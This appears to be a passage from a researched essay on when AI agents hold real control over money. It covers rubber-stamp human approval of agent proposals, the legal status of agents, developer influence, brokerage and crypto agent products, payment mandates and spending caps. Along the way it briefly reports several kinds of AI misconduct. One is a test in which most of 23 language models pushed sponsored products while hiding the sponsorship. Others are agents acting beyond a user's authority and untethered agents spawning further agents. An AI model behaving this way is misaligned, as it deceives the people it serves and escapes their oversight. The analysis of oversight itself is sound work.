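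Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If we read these rates as estimates of E, the overload effect in Aghion and Tirole's model appeared in less than a working day. Anthropic published the results when it was replacing the requests with its classifier, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have taken more care with their own files or money.

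People also accept wrong answers when nobody is rushing them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot, and sometimes made the chatbot's answer wrong. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted the chatbot more than half of the time, and that when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer over 80% of the time.

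PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the third experiment, in which half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

In Berger and colleagues' data, by contrast, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice they disagreed with. A likely reason for the gap is that these people already had their own answers, while many of Shaw and Nave's participants may have opened the chatbot because they had none. An employee who receives a finished list of trades is in much the same position as someone who asks the chatbot before forming an answer.

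By contrast, doctors and nurses answering patients' messages write most replies largely themselves, even when they can start from an AI draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and could start each one from an AI draft or a blank page. They used the draft for 58% of replies but kept more than 10% of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI drafts and almost always edited them before sending.

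Clinicians have information about their patients that the software lacks, and they can quickly see when a reply is wrong. This fits the model, in which principals keep authority over the activities they know best. Human approval rates can therefore differ between tasks, so a general rate cannot replace a measurement of the particular task. In finance, the closest records are loan officers' overrides of credit scores and funds' responses to voting advice.

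### Does an unused veto count?

One could argue that the employee who signs 400 trades unread is still in control, because the employee could refuse any of them. The employee keeps that power even without seeing a need to use it, just as a parent who lets a teenager choose dinner every night can still overrule the choice.

Two points in Aghion and Tirole's paper support this view. Subordinates may not propose a project they know the principal would refuse, so a count of refusals understates the principal's control. The same would be true of an AI system trained on its reviewers' past decisions. An uninformed principal can also withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the worst projects. The employee who signs may be unable to judge a trade, but can still refuse any trade that comes without a credible estimate of the largest possible loss.

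A veto counts only if its holder has the information, time and practical ability to use it. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, set out similar conditions for scientific work, where the person approving must be able to see the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the approval may be only ceremonial, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control. Accountants similarly disregard a right to remove a manager if the holder cannot use that right in practice.

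The employee in the example would fail for lack of time alone, because four hundred trades in an eight-hour day leave 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. The employee may also see only a company's name and an amount, or may have to propose a replacement for every trade they refuse.

A right to refuse trades gives its holder little control over the portfolio if the holder can't tell which ones to refuse, so the agent controls which shares the fund holds. The insurer still controls the arrangement as a whole, including whether the agent goes on choosing shares, because it can reduce the sum involved or end the contract, and the agent can do neither.

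Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which an informed superior deliberately leaves minor matters to a subordinate. Either could produce a 99% approval rate, so a company can't tell from the rate alone which kind of reviewer it has. It could find out by planting a few bad proposals, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops only 5% of them, a reasonable first estimate is that the veto reduces the agent's control over the trades by about 5%.

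### A working definition

An AI system holds a control right over capital when someone has given it authority that meets four conditions:

- The authority covers identifiable assets, such as an account, a portfolio or a budget.
- It leaves the system discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes that no prior instruction has fixed.
- The system's choices take effect unless someone intervenes.
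- The authority lasts beyond one decision.

The word "authority" excludes a system that moves money with a stolen password, because such a system has power over the money but nobody granted it the right to use that power. The assets must be identifiable because measuring control requires attaching an amount to each right.

The condition that a system's choices take effect unless someone objects is hardest to apply where a person must approve each choice. If that person considers the proposals before approving them, the system is an adviser and holds no control right. If the evidence shows that the person mostly approves them automatically, the condition is met in practice. A quick signature alone is not enough evidence, since an expert can judge a simple proposal in seconds.

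| Arrangement | Control right? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests shares to a saver, who considers whether to buy them | No | Nothing happens until the saver decides |
| A program buys the 500 largest companies in proportion to their value | No | The rule leaves no discretion |
| An AI agent buys one laptop for up to $2,000 | No | The authority ends with one decision |
| An AI agent trades $300,000 of a household's savings | Yes | The authority meets all four conditions |
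| An AI agent proposes trades and an employee approves them unread | Yes, but weaker | The employee could still object |

Requiring more than one decision keeps errands out of the count, but it also excludes some large mandates. An agent told only to sell a $50 million building on the best terms it can find would hold no control right, although it might direct more money in a week than a household's trading agent ever does. A count that uses this definition should list such mandates separately.

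Control rights also differ in strength. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) represents an AI system's authority as a weight between zero and one. If the system recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the firm's own process recommends 40% and the weight is 0.25, the fund holds 45%. This works for amounts that a firm can average, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to send a payment. In most arrangements, strength depends on caps, prior approval, how much time there is to reverse a decision and how easily the authority can be revoked.

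A cap on the total an agent can move per day or month restricts it more reliably than a cap on each payment. An agent that may pay any bill up to $500 can still spend $10,000 a day by paying twenty bills. Requiring prior approval weakens the agent's control right to the extent that the approver examines the proposals and can refuse them.

The time available to reverse a choice matters because once the choice is final, a person can correct it only at a cost. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the principal can pay a reversal cost to stop the project later. The principal does so only when the expected gain exceeds that cost. If undoing a purchase costs $2,000, even a perfectly informed manager will not correct a $1,500 mistake.

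Revoking an agent's access can be simple in principle but difficult in practice. A household can cancel an agent's access to its brokerage account in a few minutes and leave the shares where they are. A company whose agent pays 3,000 suppliers can cancel the agent's access just as quickly, but then someone else has to pay the suppliers.

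## Whether the controller is the AI, its user or its developer

A lawyer could object that the working definition gives AI systems a control right that they cannot hold. The law does not recognise software as a holder of rights, so every power that an AI system exercises must belong to some person. On this view, an AI agent that trades $300,000 of a household's savings is an instrument, like a telephone, and the household still directs all of its capital, so the AI-direction wedge would be zero in every case.

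### The instrument objection

A legal right needs a holder, because a court can enforce a right only for somebody. But a control right in the economists' sense is a power over an asset, and people can have that power for years without a legal right to it. Suppose a fund manager picks a fund's shares for ten years, and a court then finds that the manager's contract was void from the start. The manager never had a legal right to trade, but directed the fund's money for those ten years, and the fund still holds the shares the manager picked.

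Software cannot hold rights in the United States today, but legislators could change that. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute on electronic contracts from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, counts non-human entities such as corporations, trusts and government agencies as persons. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes two scholarly proposals for a status between having no legal standing and full personhood. One would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties without being legal persons, and the other would give them limited personhood so that they could enter into contracts.

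The weakest step in the objection is its conclusion that every power an AI system exercises "belongs to" a person. This could mean that a person is responsible for the outcome or that a person chose it, and the premises support only the first meaning. If the agent sells the household's airline shares, the sale binds the household, though nobody there decided to sell. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the AI has a legal right to sell the shares, but not the claim that no human chose to sell them.

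A defender of the objection could reply that no human chooses how a coin lands either, yet the coin doesn't control the money bet on it. This shows that an AI doesn't control money merely because no human chose what happens to it. But a coin lands the same way whatever the airline earns, while an AI agent's decision to sell depends on its data, instructions and training. Someone who can change these can change what the agent does with the money, much as someone who loads a coin can change who wins the bet.

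### Software as a tool

In law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between a principal and third parties, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the principal and the agent must both consent to the agent acting under the principal's control. Software cannot consent to anything, so they regard it as a tool. They also note that lawsuits and lost pay discipline human agents but not programs.

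Companies have an interest in holding the AI itself responsible. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. When the customer claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a person would give firms a way to avoid liability.

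Under agency law, however, one person can make a choice that another has to pay for. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose employer says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because it was reasonable to believe that the employer would accept the cost. The employer therefore has to pay for a courier that the assistant chose. The same would be true if software did the assistant's job.

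The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leads to a similar result for contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew about it. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A household that switches on a trading agent intends it to trade, but that intention is much more general than an intention to sell the airline shares.

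In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws attributed a machine's acts to the person "operating or programing the machine". One of its examples was a carmaker whose computer orders parts within preset limits. The carmaker could easily be both operator and programmer, whereas a household operates an AI agent that another company has programmed. The Conference also foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

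Under the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. This exception doesn't apply if the household's own agent sells the wrong shares, and the household would usually have to rely on the general law of mistake.

### Companies for AI agents to run

In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, a company working with the state on the plan, proposed a new kind of legal entity called an "artificial intelligence company" (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on debts and sue.

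Each company would have a single member, either a person or another entity, who must provide enough capital. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to provide that capital, or after using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test, and it could not engage in banking. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months.

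Under this proposal, the company would hold the legal rights, not the AI agent. The member would presumably receive whatever the company earned, so if the agent had real discretion, the AI-direction wedge on the company's assets would be the same as for a household's trading account. But the wedge would be easier to measure, because one balance sheet would show the amount and one log would show the decisions.

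Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed something more radical earlier in 2026, letting AI agents own their companies as well as manage them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that the threat of bankruptcy or confiscation could restrain an agent that valued its own survival. The two proposals would have opposite effects on the wedge:

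| Who holds $300,000 that an AI agent directs | Who receives the gains | AI control minus AI cash-flow share |
|---|---|---|
| A household | The household | 100 − 0 = 100 points |
| A Delaware artificial intelligence company | Presumably its member | 100 − 0 = 100 points |
| A company that the AI agent owns, as Milei proposed | The AI agent | 100 − 100 = 0 points |

The wedge in the last row is zero because the agent would own the money it directs, so that money would no longer be human-owned capital. If a country adopted Milei's proposal, its reported wedge could therefore fall even as AI agents directed a growing share of its wealth. The country would also need to publish how much the agents owned to show that growth.

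### Agents that nobody answers for

Some agents may have no accountable person behind them. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Cowen and Pearson, 2026) calls an agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold to account. Someone may release an agent on purpose, or intend to supervise it and then die. Its creator may live in a country that foreign courts cannot reach, or its formal owner may be an empty shell company. An agent may also start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who began the chain.

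Suppose a man puts $300,000 in an account for an agent to trade, tells nobody and dies. His heirs may own the money from then on, but they can't instruct the agent because they don't know the account exists. A lawyer can still name an owner, so the objection that the agent is only an instrument holds for ownership, but it is wrong about who directs the money until the heirs or the broker find the account.

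Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold capital that a court could seize. They treat this as a thought experiment, since AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. The requirement would work only if the agent had a lasting identity, cared about money and faced a legal system able to take that money. They credit the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib with one way to create the identity, which is to set up a company that acts through a secret cryptographic key. Whoever signs with the key acts as the company.

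They doubt the key would solve the problem, because the company that pays a fine may not have made the decision. An agent could work through several companies, share its key or act without one. A register of such companies could list assets and owners accurately and still miss a change in the model that makes the decisions.

### Deployers, developers and platforms

Most agents do have people and firms behind them, often several. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that agency law fits AI agents badly, partly because it assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer that built an application around it and the user who gives it a task. The model's provider shapes its reasoning directly through training and filters, whereas a rival can influence a human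 agent by bribing or arguing with them.

More than one party can share the deployer's role. According to the Network Law Review, individual users seldom program and deploy the agents that supposedly act for them. A household may choose the goal and the amount while a brokerage writes the hidden instructions and decides which investments the agent can see. Both are then deployers, and each controls the parts it sets.

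This division matters because the parties can want different things. Under US agency law, an agent owes its principal undivided loyalty, and Cheong and colleagues argue that software that serves several parties can't provide it. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship.

In investing, such a bias could be hard to notice. Suppose two funds track the same index, one charging 0.1% a year and the other 0.5%, and the household has told its agent to buy an index fund. If the developer has trained the model to prefer the more expensive fund, which pays the developer a commission, the household loses $1,200 a year on $300,000. The agent has still followed its instruction exactly, because the household didn't say which index fund to buy. The developer made that choice through training, so it has exercised a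 residual control right over the choice of fund.

The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers in this position "shadow principals". According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee argues that they influence AI agents in lasting but hidden ways and fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) proposes adapting agency law to cover them instead of abandoning it.

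Platforms such as banks, brokers and online shops have a different power, because they can keep an agent from using an account. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an agent for a rare book without setting a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment. They also cite a March 2026 preliminary injunction in which a US court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to shop on Amazon.

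| Party | What it can decide | What it usually cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The goal, the amount, the permitted assets and when to stop | How the model settles what the instructions leave open |
| Developer | How the model tends to settle those matters, for all deployers at once | How much money each deployer entrusts to it |
| Platform | Whether the agent may act in an account, and which orders to block | What the agent proposes |

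### Who may let an agent into an account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether a customer who may place trades by hand may also have an AI agent place them. They treat this as a question about a residual control right. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the privileges the account already carries. The account holder can revoke this authority, and the agent acts under the account holder's identity and may do nothing that the account holder could not do. The right concerns only whether the account is used by hand or by software.

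Zhang and Xu model a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, such as the time a user spends writing detailed instructions. The three then bargain over the value that automation creates. The model divides this value using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

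A platform's right to refuse an agent can discourage the user from improving the agent's work. Suppose an agent creates $90 of value if the user, the agent provider and the platform cooperate. If the platform has a veto, no value is created unless all three cooperate, and each receives $30. If the user and the agent provider could obtain $60 without the platform, they receive $40 each and the platform $10. Now suppose the user could raise all these values by a third by spending $12 worth of time on better instructions. This would bring the user an extra $10 if the platform had a veto and about $13.30 if it did not. The user would therefore make the effort only if the platform had no veto, although it would create an extra $30 of total value either way.

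Zhang and Xu compare three regimes:

- Under platform control, the platform may exclude agents at its discretion. It can protect its systems and other customers, but users and agent providers invest too little because the platform could later shut them out or demand a larger share.
- Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to send an agent. Investment rises, but agent providers spend too little on safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.
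- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as clear authorisation, a record that others can audit and limits on how often it contacts the platform. It may still refuse any other agent.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification can lead to smaller losses than either of the other regimes. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not evidence about actual banks or brokers. The best regime depends on the setting, and platform control looks better where harm to third parties is the main concern. Certification would also give control to whoever writes the requirements, because they would decide which agents may handle money.

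In the model, the user and the agent provider bargain together against the platform. That is reasonable for a dispute over access, but in the example of the two index funds, the agent provider takes the user's money. In that case, a protected right to send an agent into an account would strengthen both the user's and the developer's control over the user's savings.

### An update that no user asked for

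Suppose 1,000 households each let an AI agent invest $300,000, or $300 million in all. Each household tells its agent to grow the savings over twenty years without losing more than 15% in any one year. The agents all use the same model, and they keep about 60% of the money in shares. One night the developer updates the model, and over the next week the agents cut the proportion in shares to 50% by selling $30 million of them. Who gained control of the money, given that no household changed its instructions?

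The developer has an obvious claim to be the controller, since its update was the only thing that changed. A household can move at most $300,000, while the developer moved a hundred times as much and could do something similar next month. But if the update was meant to improve the model's arithmetic, the developer caused the sales without choosing them, and may have learned of them from its customers' complaints. It had also been able to update the model since the households switched on their agents, so the update used a power it already had.

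One argument that the AI system is the controller is that no person ever chose between 60% and 50%. The same instructions left the percentage open for both models, and the old one settled on 60% and the new one on 50%. However, AI systems directed the whole $300 million both before and after the update. Someone who regards the updated model as a new system could say that it gained control, but only the control that the old system lost.

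The households can argue that they were in charge throughout. They accepted a service with automatic updates, just as a fund company's clients accept that it may replace a manager, and any of them could have fixed the proportion of shares or closed the account. This argument is convincing if the developer announced the change and let them test the new version or keep the old one. It is much weaker if they first learned of the change from a monthly statement, because a right to leave is of little use to people who don't know they have a reason to leave. Even then, the update took no decision away from them, because they had not chosen the 60% either.

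The brokerage that holds the accounts carried out every sale and could have refused. It may also have been the only party able to see 1,000 customers selling at once and stop them all. If it had, the accounts would have stayed at 60% in shares, a figure it had no part in choosing. The update did not change its power to block orders.

On these facts, the update revealed a power that the developer already had, and nobody gained control that night. How much of the result to attribute to the developer depends on what it knew. If it compared two versions of the model, saw that one would hold fewer shares and released that one for this reason, people at the developer chose the lower proportion. The agents could then decide only which shares to sell and what to buy instead. Test results and release notes from before the update would be the best evidence of such a choice.

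If the developer did not know, the $300 million should count once, as capital under AI direction, with a note that the developer could change how all 1,000 agents invest. Counting it again under the developer would bring the total capital under direction to $600 million, twice what the households own.

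## Authority to trade, spend and manage cash

The agents that sold $30 million of shares after an update had disposal power, which is the power to buy, sell, spend or transfer an asset. Ordinary trading programs have long had this power too. They meet every condition in the working definition of a control right except discretion, so the hardest question about trading software is usually how much discretion it has.

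### From an index rule to a free choice

If a pension fund had $5 million to put into shares, an index program like the one in the insurer's fund would have no discretion over the money.

An execution algorithm has a little control over the capital it trades. For example, a fund manager might decide to buy 100,000 of a company's shares at about $50 each and have an algorithm split the order into a thousand smaller ones, so that the purchase doesn't push up the price. The algorithm chooses the timing and size of each small order. If good timing saves 0.1% of the price, those choices are worth about $5,000, so recording the full $5 million as under the algorithm's control would overstate its role a thousandfold.

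A quantitative strategy also selects the companies. In a simple version, analysts write a formula that scores 3,000 companies on price, profit and debt, and a program buys the 100 with the highest scores. Any competent trader with the same formula and data would produce the same list, though it may surprise the analysts, so their formula determines the selection. This is less true if the program trains a model to predict returns and retrains it every month. The analysts then choose the data and what to predict, but nobody chooses how much a company's debt should count against it.

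An AI agent can have far more discretion. If the fund tells it to invest in companies that will benefit from an ageing population, the agent decides which companies those are, how much of each to buy and when to sell.

The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II, 2014) defines trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of an order with little or no human involvement. These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues.

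| Software | What it chooses | Algorithmic trading in the EU? | Control right over the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index program | Nothing that the rule leaves open | Yes | No |
| Execution algorithm | Timing and size of small orders | Yes | No, at most over the timing |
| Fixed scoring formula | Nothing that the formula leaves open | Yes | No |
| Model that retrains itself | Which companies to prefer | Yes | Yes, if nobody reviews its choices |
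| AI agent with a broad goal | Companies, amounts and timing | Yes | Yes, if nobody reviews its choices |

The EU definition suits its purpose, because a faulty program can flood a market with orders no matter who chose the shares. But nearly all trading could be algorithmic in this sense while people still made every investment decision. EU trade reports are more informative in one respect, because they identify the algorithm behind an investment decision separately from the one that executes it.

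### What customers still approve

Retail customers can now choose among several of these levels of discretion in a single product. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, opened its accounts to AI agents in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reports that a user can ask an agent for one recommendation, have it make one trade a day for a week, or give it an investment thesis and let it run a strategy. Only the third option clearly gives the agent a control right.

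Coinbase's launch announcement includes an example in which the agent has very little discretion. A user wants to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the cheapest time of day. The agent studies 30 days of hourly prices, picks an hour and schedules a $20 purchase every day for two weeks. If the user has fixed the asset and the amount, the agent has chosen only the time of day for $280 of purchases. In another example, a user wants to move over several months to a portfolio of 60% bitcoin, 20% ether and 20% solana, and to buy when prices dip. The user has set the final allocation but may let the agent decide how quickly to reach it.

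An agent could trade from a separate portfolio or from the user's main account. In June, Coinbase said exact rules on trade size and spending would come "soon". By late August, Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) listed caps on trade size among the user settings. Before those caps were available, a user who connected the main account had to rely more on the agent following its instructions.

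Robinhood (2026), a US broker, lets customers connect their own AI agents. An agent can trade only the money that the customer puts into a dedicated account. The customer gets a phone notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood warns that an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one, and that the broker does not supervise or audit the agents.

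In September, Robinhood announced agents built into its app. By default, the customer has to approve each trade, but can turn this requirement off at any time. Under the working definition, turning it off can change the agent from an adviser into the holder of a control right. However, a customer who approves every trade the agent proposes has already given it most of the same control.

Finder's comparison of five platforms makes similar distinctions possible elsewhere. The companies use the word "approve" for quite different things:

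| Product | What the customer approves | Does the AI system hold a control right? |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Advisor | Every action | No, if the customer considers each one |
| Robinhood's in-app agents, default setting | Every trade | No, if the customer considers each one |
| Robinhood's in-app agents, approval turned off | The strategy and its limits | Yes, if the strategy leaves choices open |
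| Public's agents | The agent, before it starts | Yes, if its instructions leave choices open |
| Composer, from SoFi | Trading rules, which AI can help write | No, if the rules settle every trade |

Composer is the least obvious case. An AI system can draft the whole strategy, and a customer who switches it on without understanding it hasn't really chosen it over another. But the rules stay fixed until the customer changes them, so the system influences only that one decision. If the customer asked for new rules every week and always accepted them, the system would in effect be managing the portfolio.

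According to Finder, customers bear the investment risk on all five platforms. They therefore keep the whole cash-flow right, including the losses, even after handing over the choice of investments. US investor protection insurance doesn't change this, because it replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails but doesn't cover losses from bad trades.

A fund that advertises itself as run by AI may still leave trading decisions to its managers. If a model ranks shares every month and the managers debate the list before buying anything, the model is an adviser. If the managers buy the top 50 every month and have never removed one, they may have handed over the decision. The fund's marketing is poor evidence of who decides, and a log of the shares that managers removed would be much better.

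The number of people using trading agents is growing quickly from a small base. The Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. Robinhood put the figure at over 150,000 by late September. These figures don't measure how much control the agents have, and a Robinhood executive told The Information that customers mostly treated the accounts as a place to experiment, with some seeming to use them mainly for research. Robinhood said agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account, but that count includes looking up a share price.

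### An instruction that means more than one thing

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists the risk that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Ruppert describes brokers as moving from discussing agents to early practical deployment. The types they are exploring include agents that devise and execute trading strategies.

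An agent's actual permissions can differ from those the customer intended. If a customer tells an agent to buy only shares but the account also allows options, the agent can still buy options against the customer's instructions. A customer may also give an instruction that requires interpretation. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide how large a rise is dramatic and how much to sell.

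An agent that sold a quarter of the shares after a week of violent price swings would be using ordinary discretion, but selling all of them after a morning of slightly unsettled trading would probably exceed its authority, even though the customer never named a percentage. Agency law offers a reasonable test, which is whether someone in the agent's position could reasonably have read the instruction as allowing the sale. Under the same test, an employer had to pay for the assistant's $150 courier. The test will leave some cases unsettled, but a measure of control that ignored those cases would have to treat every vague instruction as granting either no authority or unlimited authority.

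### What a payment mandate fixes

Payments companies have tried to make authority more exact by writing it into signed digital documents. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in securely. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay.

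Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate records the user's constraints before anyone has chosen a particular basket of goods, while a closed one authorises a specific amount for a finished basket.

If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user asks for something, and the shopping agent puts together a basket with a merchant.
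2. The merchant signs the finished checkout, including the price, and the agent selects a payment method.
3. A trusted screen shows the user the details. The user confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and this produces two signed, closed mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The card network may check the mandate too.
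5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. A hash of the merchant's checkout links the two mandates, so the agent can't get approval for a $40 toaster and then use that approval to pay for a $400 one. The trusted screen must not rely on a language model, and all the checks must run as ordinary, predictable code.

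If the user wants to leave, they first sign open mandates that contain limits and the agent's public key, a code that lets others recognise the agent's signature. The agent later finds a basket and signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant checks the basket against the limits in the open checkout mandate, while the payment company and, if it takes part, the network check the payment against the limits in the open payment mandate. A merchant or payment company that can't tell whether a limit has been met can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase.

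The limits in a mandate determine how much the agent may choose. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints on the payee, the range of amounts and the means of payment. For checkout, a summary by Eco mentions permitted merchants and acceptable items. An open mandate normally covers one purchase, and the agent may present it again only if the first attempt fails. A separate constraint, together with a budget that caps total spending, lets the agent reuse the mandate.

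This distinction happens to match the requirement that a control right last beyond one decision:

| What the user signs | What the agent may choose | Control right? |
|---|---|---|
| An $85 pair of running shoes from one shop | Nothing after the signature | No |
| One pair of running shoes under $100 from any of three shops | The shoes, the shop and the moment | No, the authority ends with one purchase |
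| Repeated purchases of household goods from three shops, up to $500 in total | Which goods, how many and when | Yes |
| Repeated purchases of one brand of printer paper from one shop, up to $500 in total | How much paper and when | Yes, but only over quantity and timing |

The $85 basket and the $500 budget also produce different evidence. The basket's record contains the user's approval of the exact purchase, while the budget's record contains the user's approval of the limits and the agent's signature on each purchase. A reader can therefore tell the user's decisions from the agent's. This distinction is less reliable if the company that provides the agent signs for the user, which AP2 also allows, because the record then relies on the company's claim that the user agreed.

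OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that requirement to disappear and argues that it should, because an agent that needs approval each time only speeds up checkout. Wagman imagines a user who gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered.

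Wagman concludes that authority to spend is not authority to judge. This is persuasive as a point about who should bear the loss, since a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood it. But it goes too far as a description of control, because a user who signs a $5,000 limit without naming a hotel leaves the agent to judge which one to book. The user still hasn't authorised a booking for the wrong weekend if the instructions gave the right one.

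AP2 can enforce only the parts of an instruction that someone has turned into rules. Each new type of constraint needs a precise definition and a method for evaluating it, so "no more than one kilometre from the beach" could become one, but "somewhere the children will like" probably couldn't. The vague parts stay in the conversation between user and agent, where the merchant and the card network can't check them. Measuring an agent's control by its signed limits therefore gives the most it could do through the protocol, though the user's instructions may allow considerably less.

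### A small budget that renews every day

Suppose a small business lets an agent spend up to $50 a day on office supplies from an account that holds $20,000. The limit resets every morning, so the agent can spend $18,250 over a year without further approval.

The agent's authority over $50 counts as control over capital, despite the small amount, because it meets all four conditions. Deciding which figure to record is harder. The full $20,000 is too high, because the owner can spend the rest of the account on anything and the agent has no say in it. But $50 is too low if nobody looks at the purchases for months.

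How much an agent can misspend before it is stopped depends on how often its owner checks. With a cap of $50 a day, an owner who reads the statement every Friday can stop a bad pattern after at most $350, while an owner who reads it once a year may not find out until the agent has spent $18,250. A record should therefore contain the cap, the renewal period and the interval between reviews. The cap at a given moment is a stock and spending over a year is a flow, so which one to report depends on the measure needed.

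How much an agent can spend also depends on how the software counts its spending. Dakota, whose payment software gives agents mandates with a cap for each period, says it has closed a loophole. To raise an agent's cap, a customer used to have to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which started with nothing spent. An agent that had already spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly cap could then spend another $20,000 under a new $20,000 cap, for a total of $29,000 that month. Now the earlier spending carries over, so the agent would have $11,000 left.

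Caps on each payee can mislead in a similar way. Dakota distinguishes them from caps on an agent's total spending in a period. If an agent may pay each of 40 suppliers up to $1,000 a month and has no overall cap, it can pay them $40,000 a month in total. Dakota also subtracts scheduled payments from the agent's remaining budget before they are made, and counts a payment due next month against next month's budget. Counting only completed payments would overstate how much the agent could still spend.

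A renewing cap has a different effect on trading than on spending. If an agent may sell $1,000 of shares a day and reinvest the proceeds, it can replace an entire $20,000 portfolio in 20 trading days. The money stays in the account, invested as the agent chose, so the agent ends up directing the whole $20,000, although the owner has about a month to notice and object. Under a spending cap, the owner keeps full control of any money the agent isn't yet permitted to spend.

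Agents can also combine the authority to spend with the authority to trade. SiliconANGLE describes a Coinbase workflow in which an agent pays a few cents for market data, analyses it and makes a trade based on the result. In its documentation, Coinbase treats the payment and the trade as separate actions and tells users to set a data budget as well as trading instructions. A register of control rights should also record them separately, because an agent with a $10 data budget could be directing a $10,000 portfolio.

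### Managing a bank's cash

Companies and banks also have to decide how much cash to keep available and when to send it. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) tested whether a general AI model could make such decisions for a bank. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the study.

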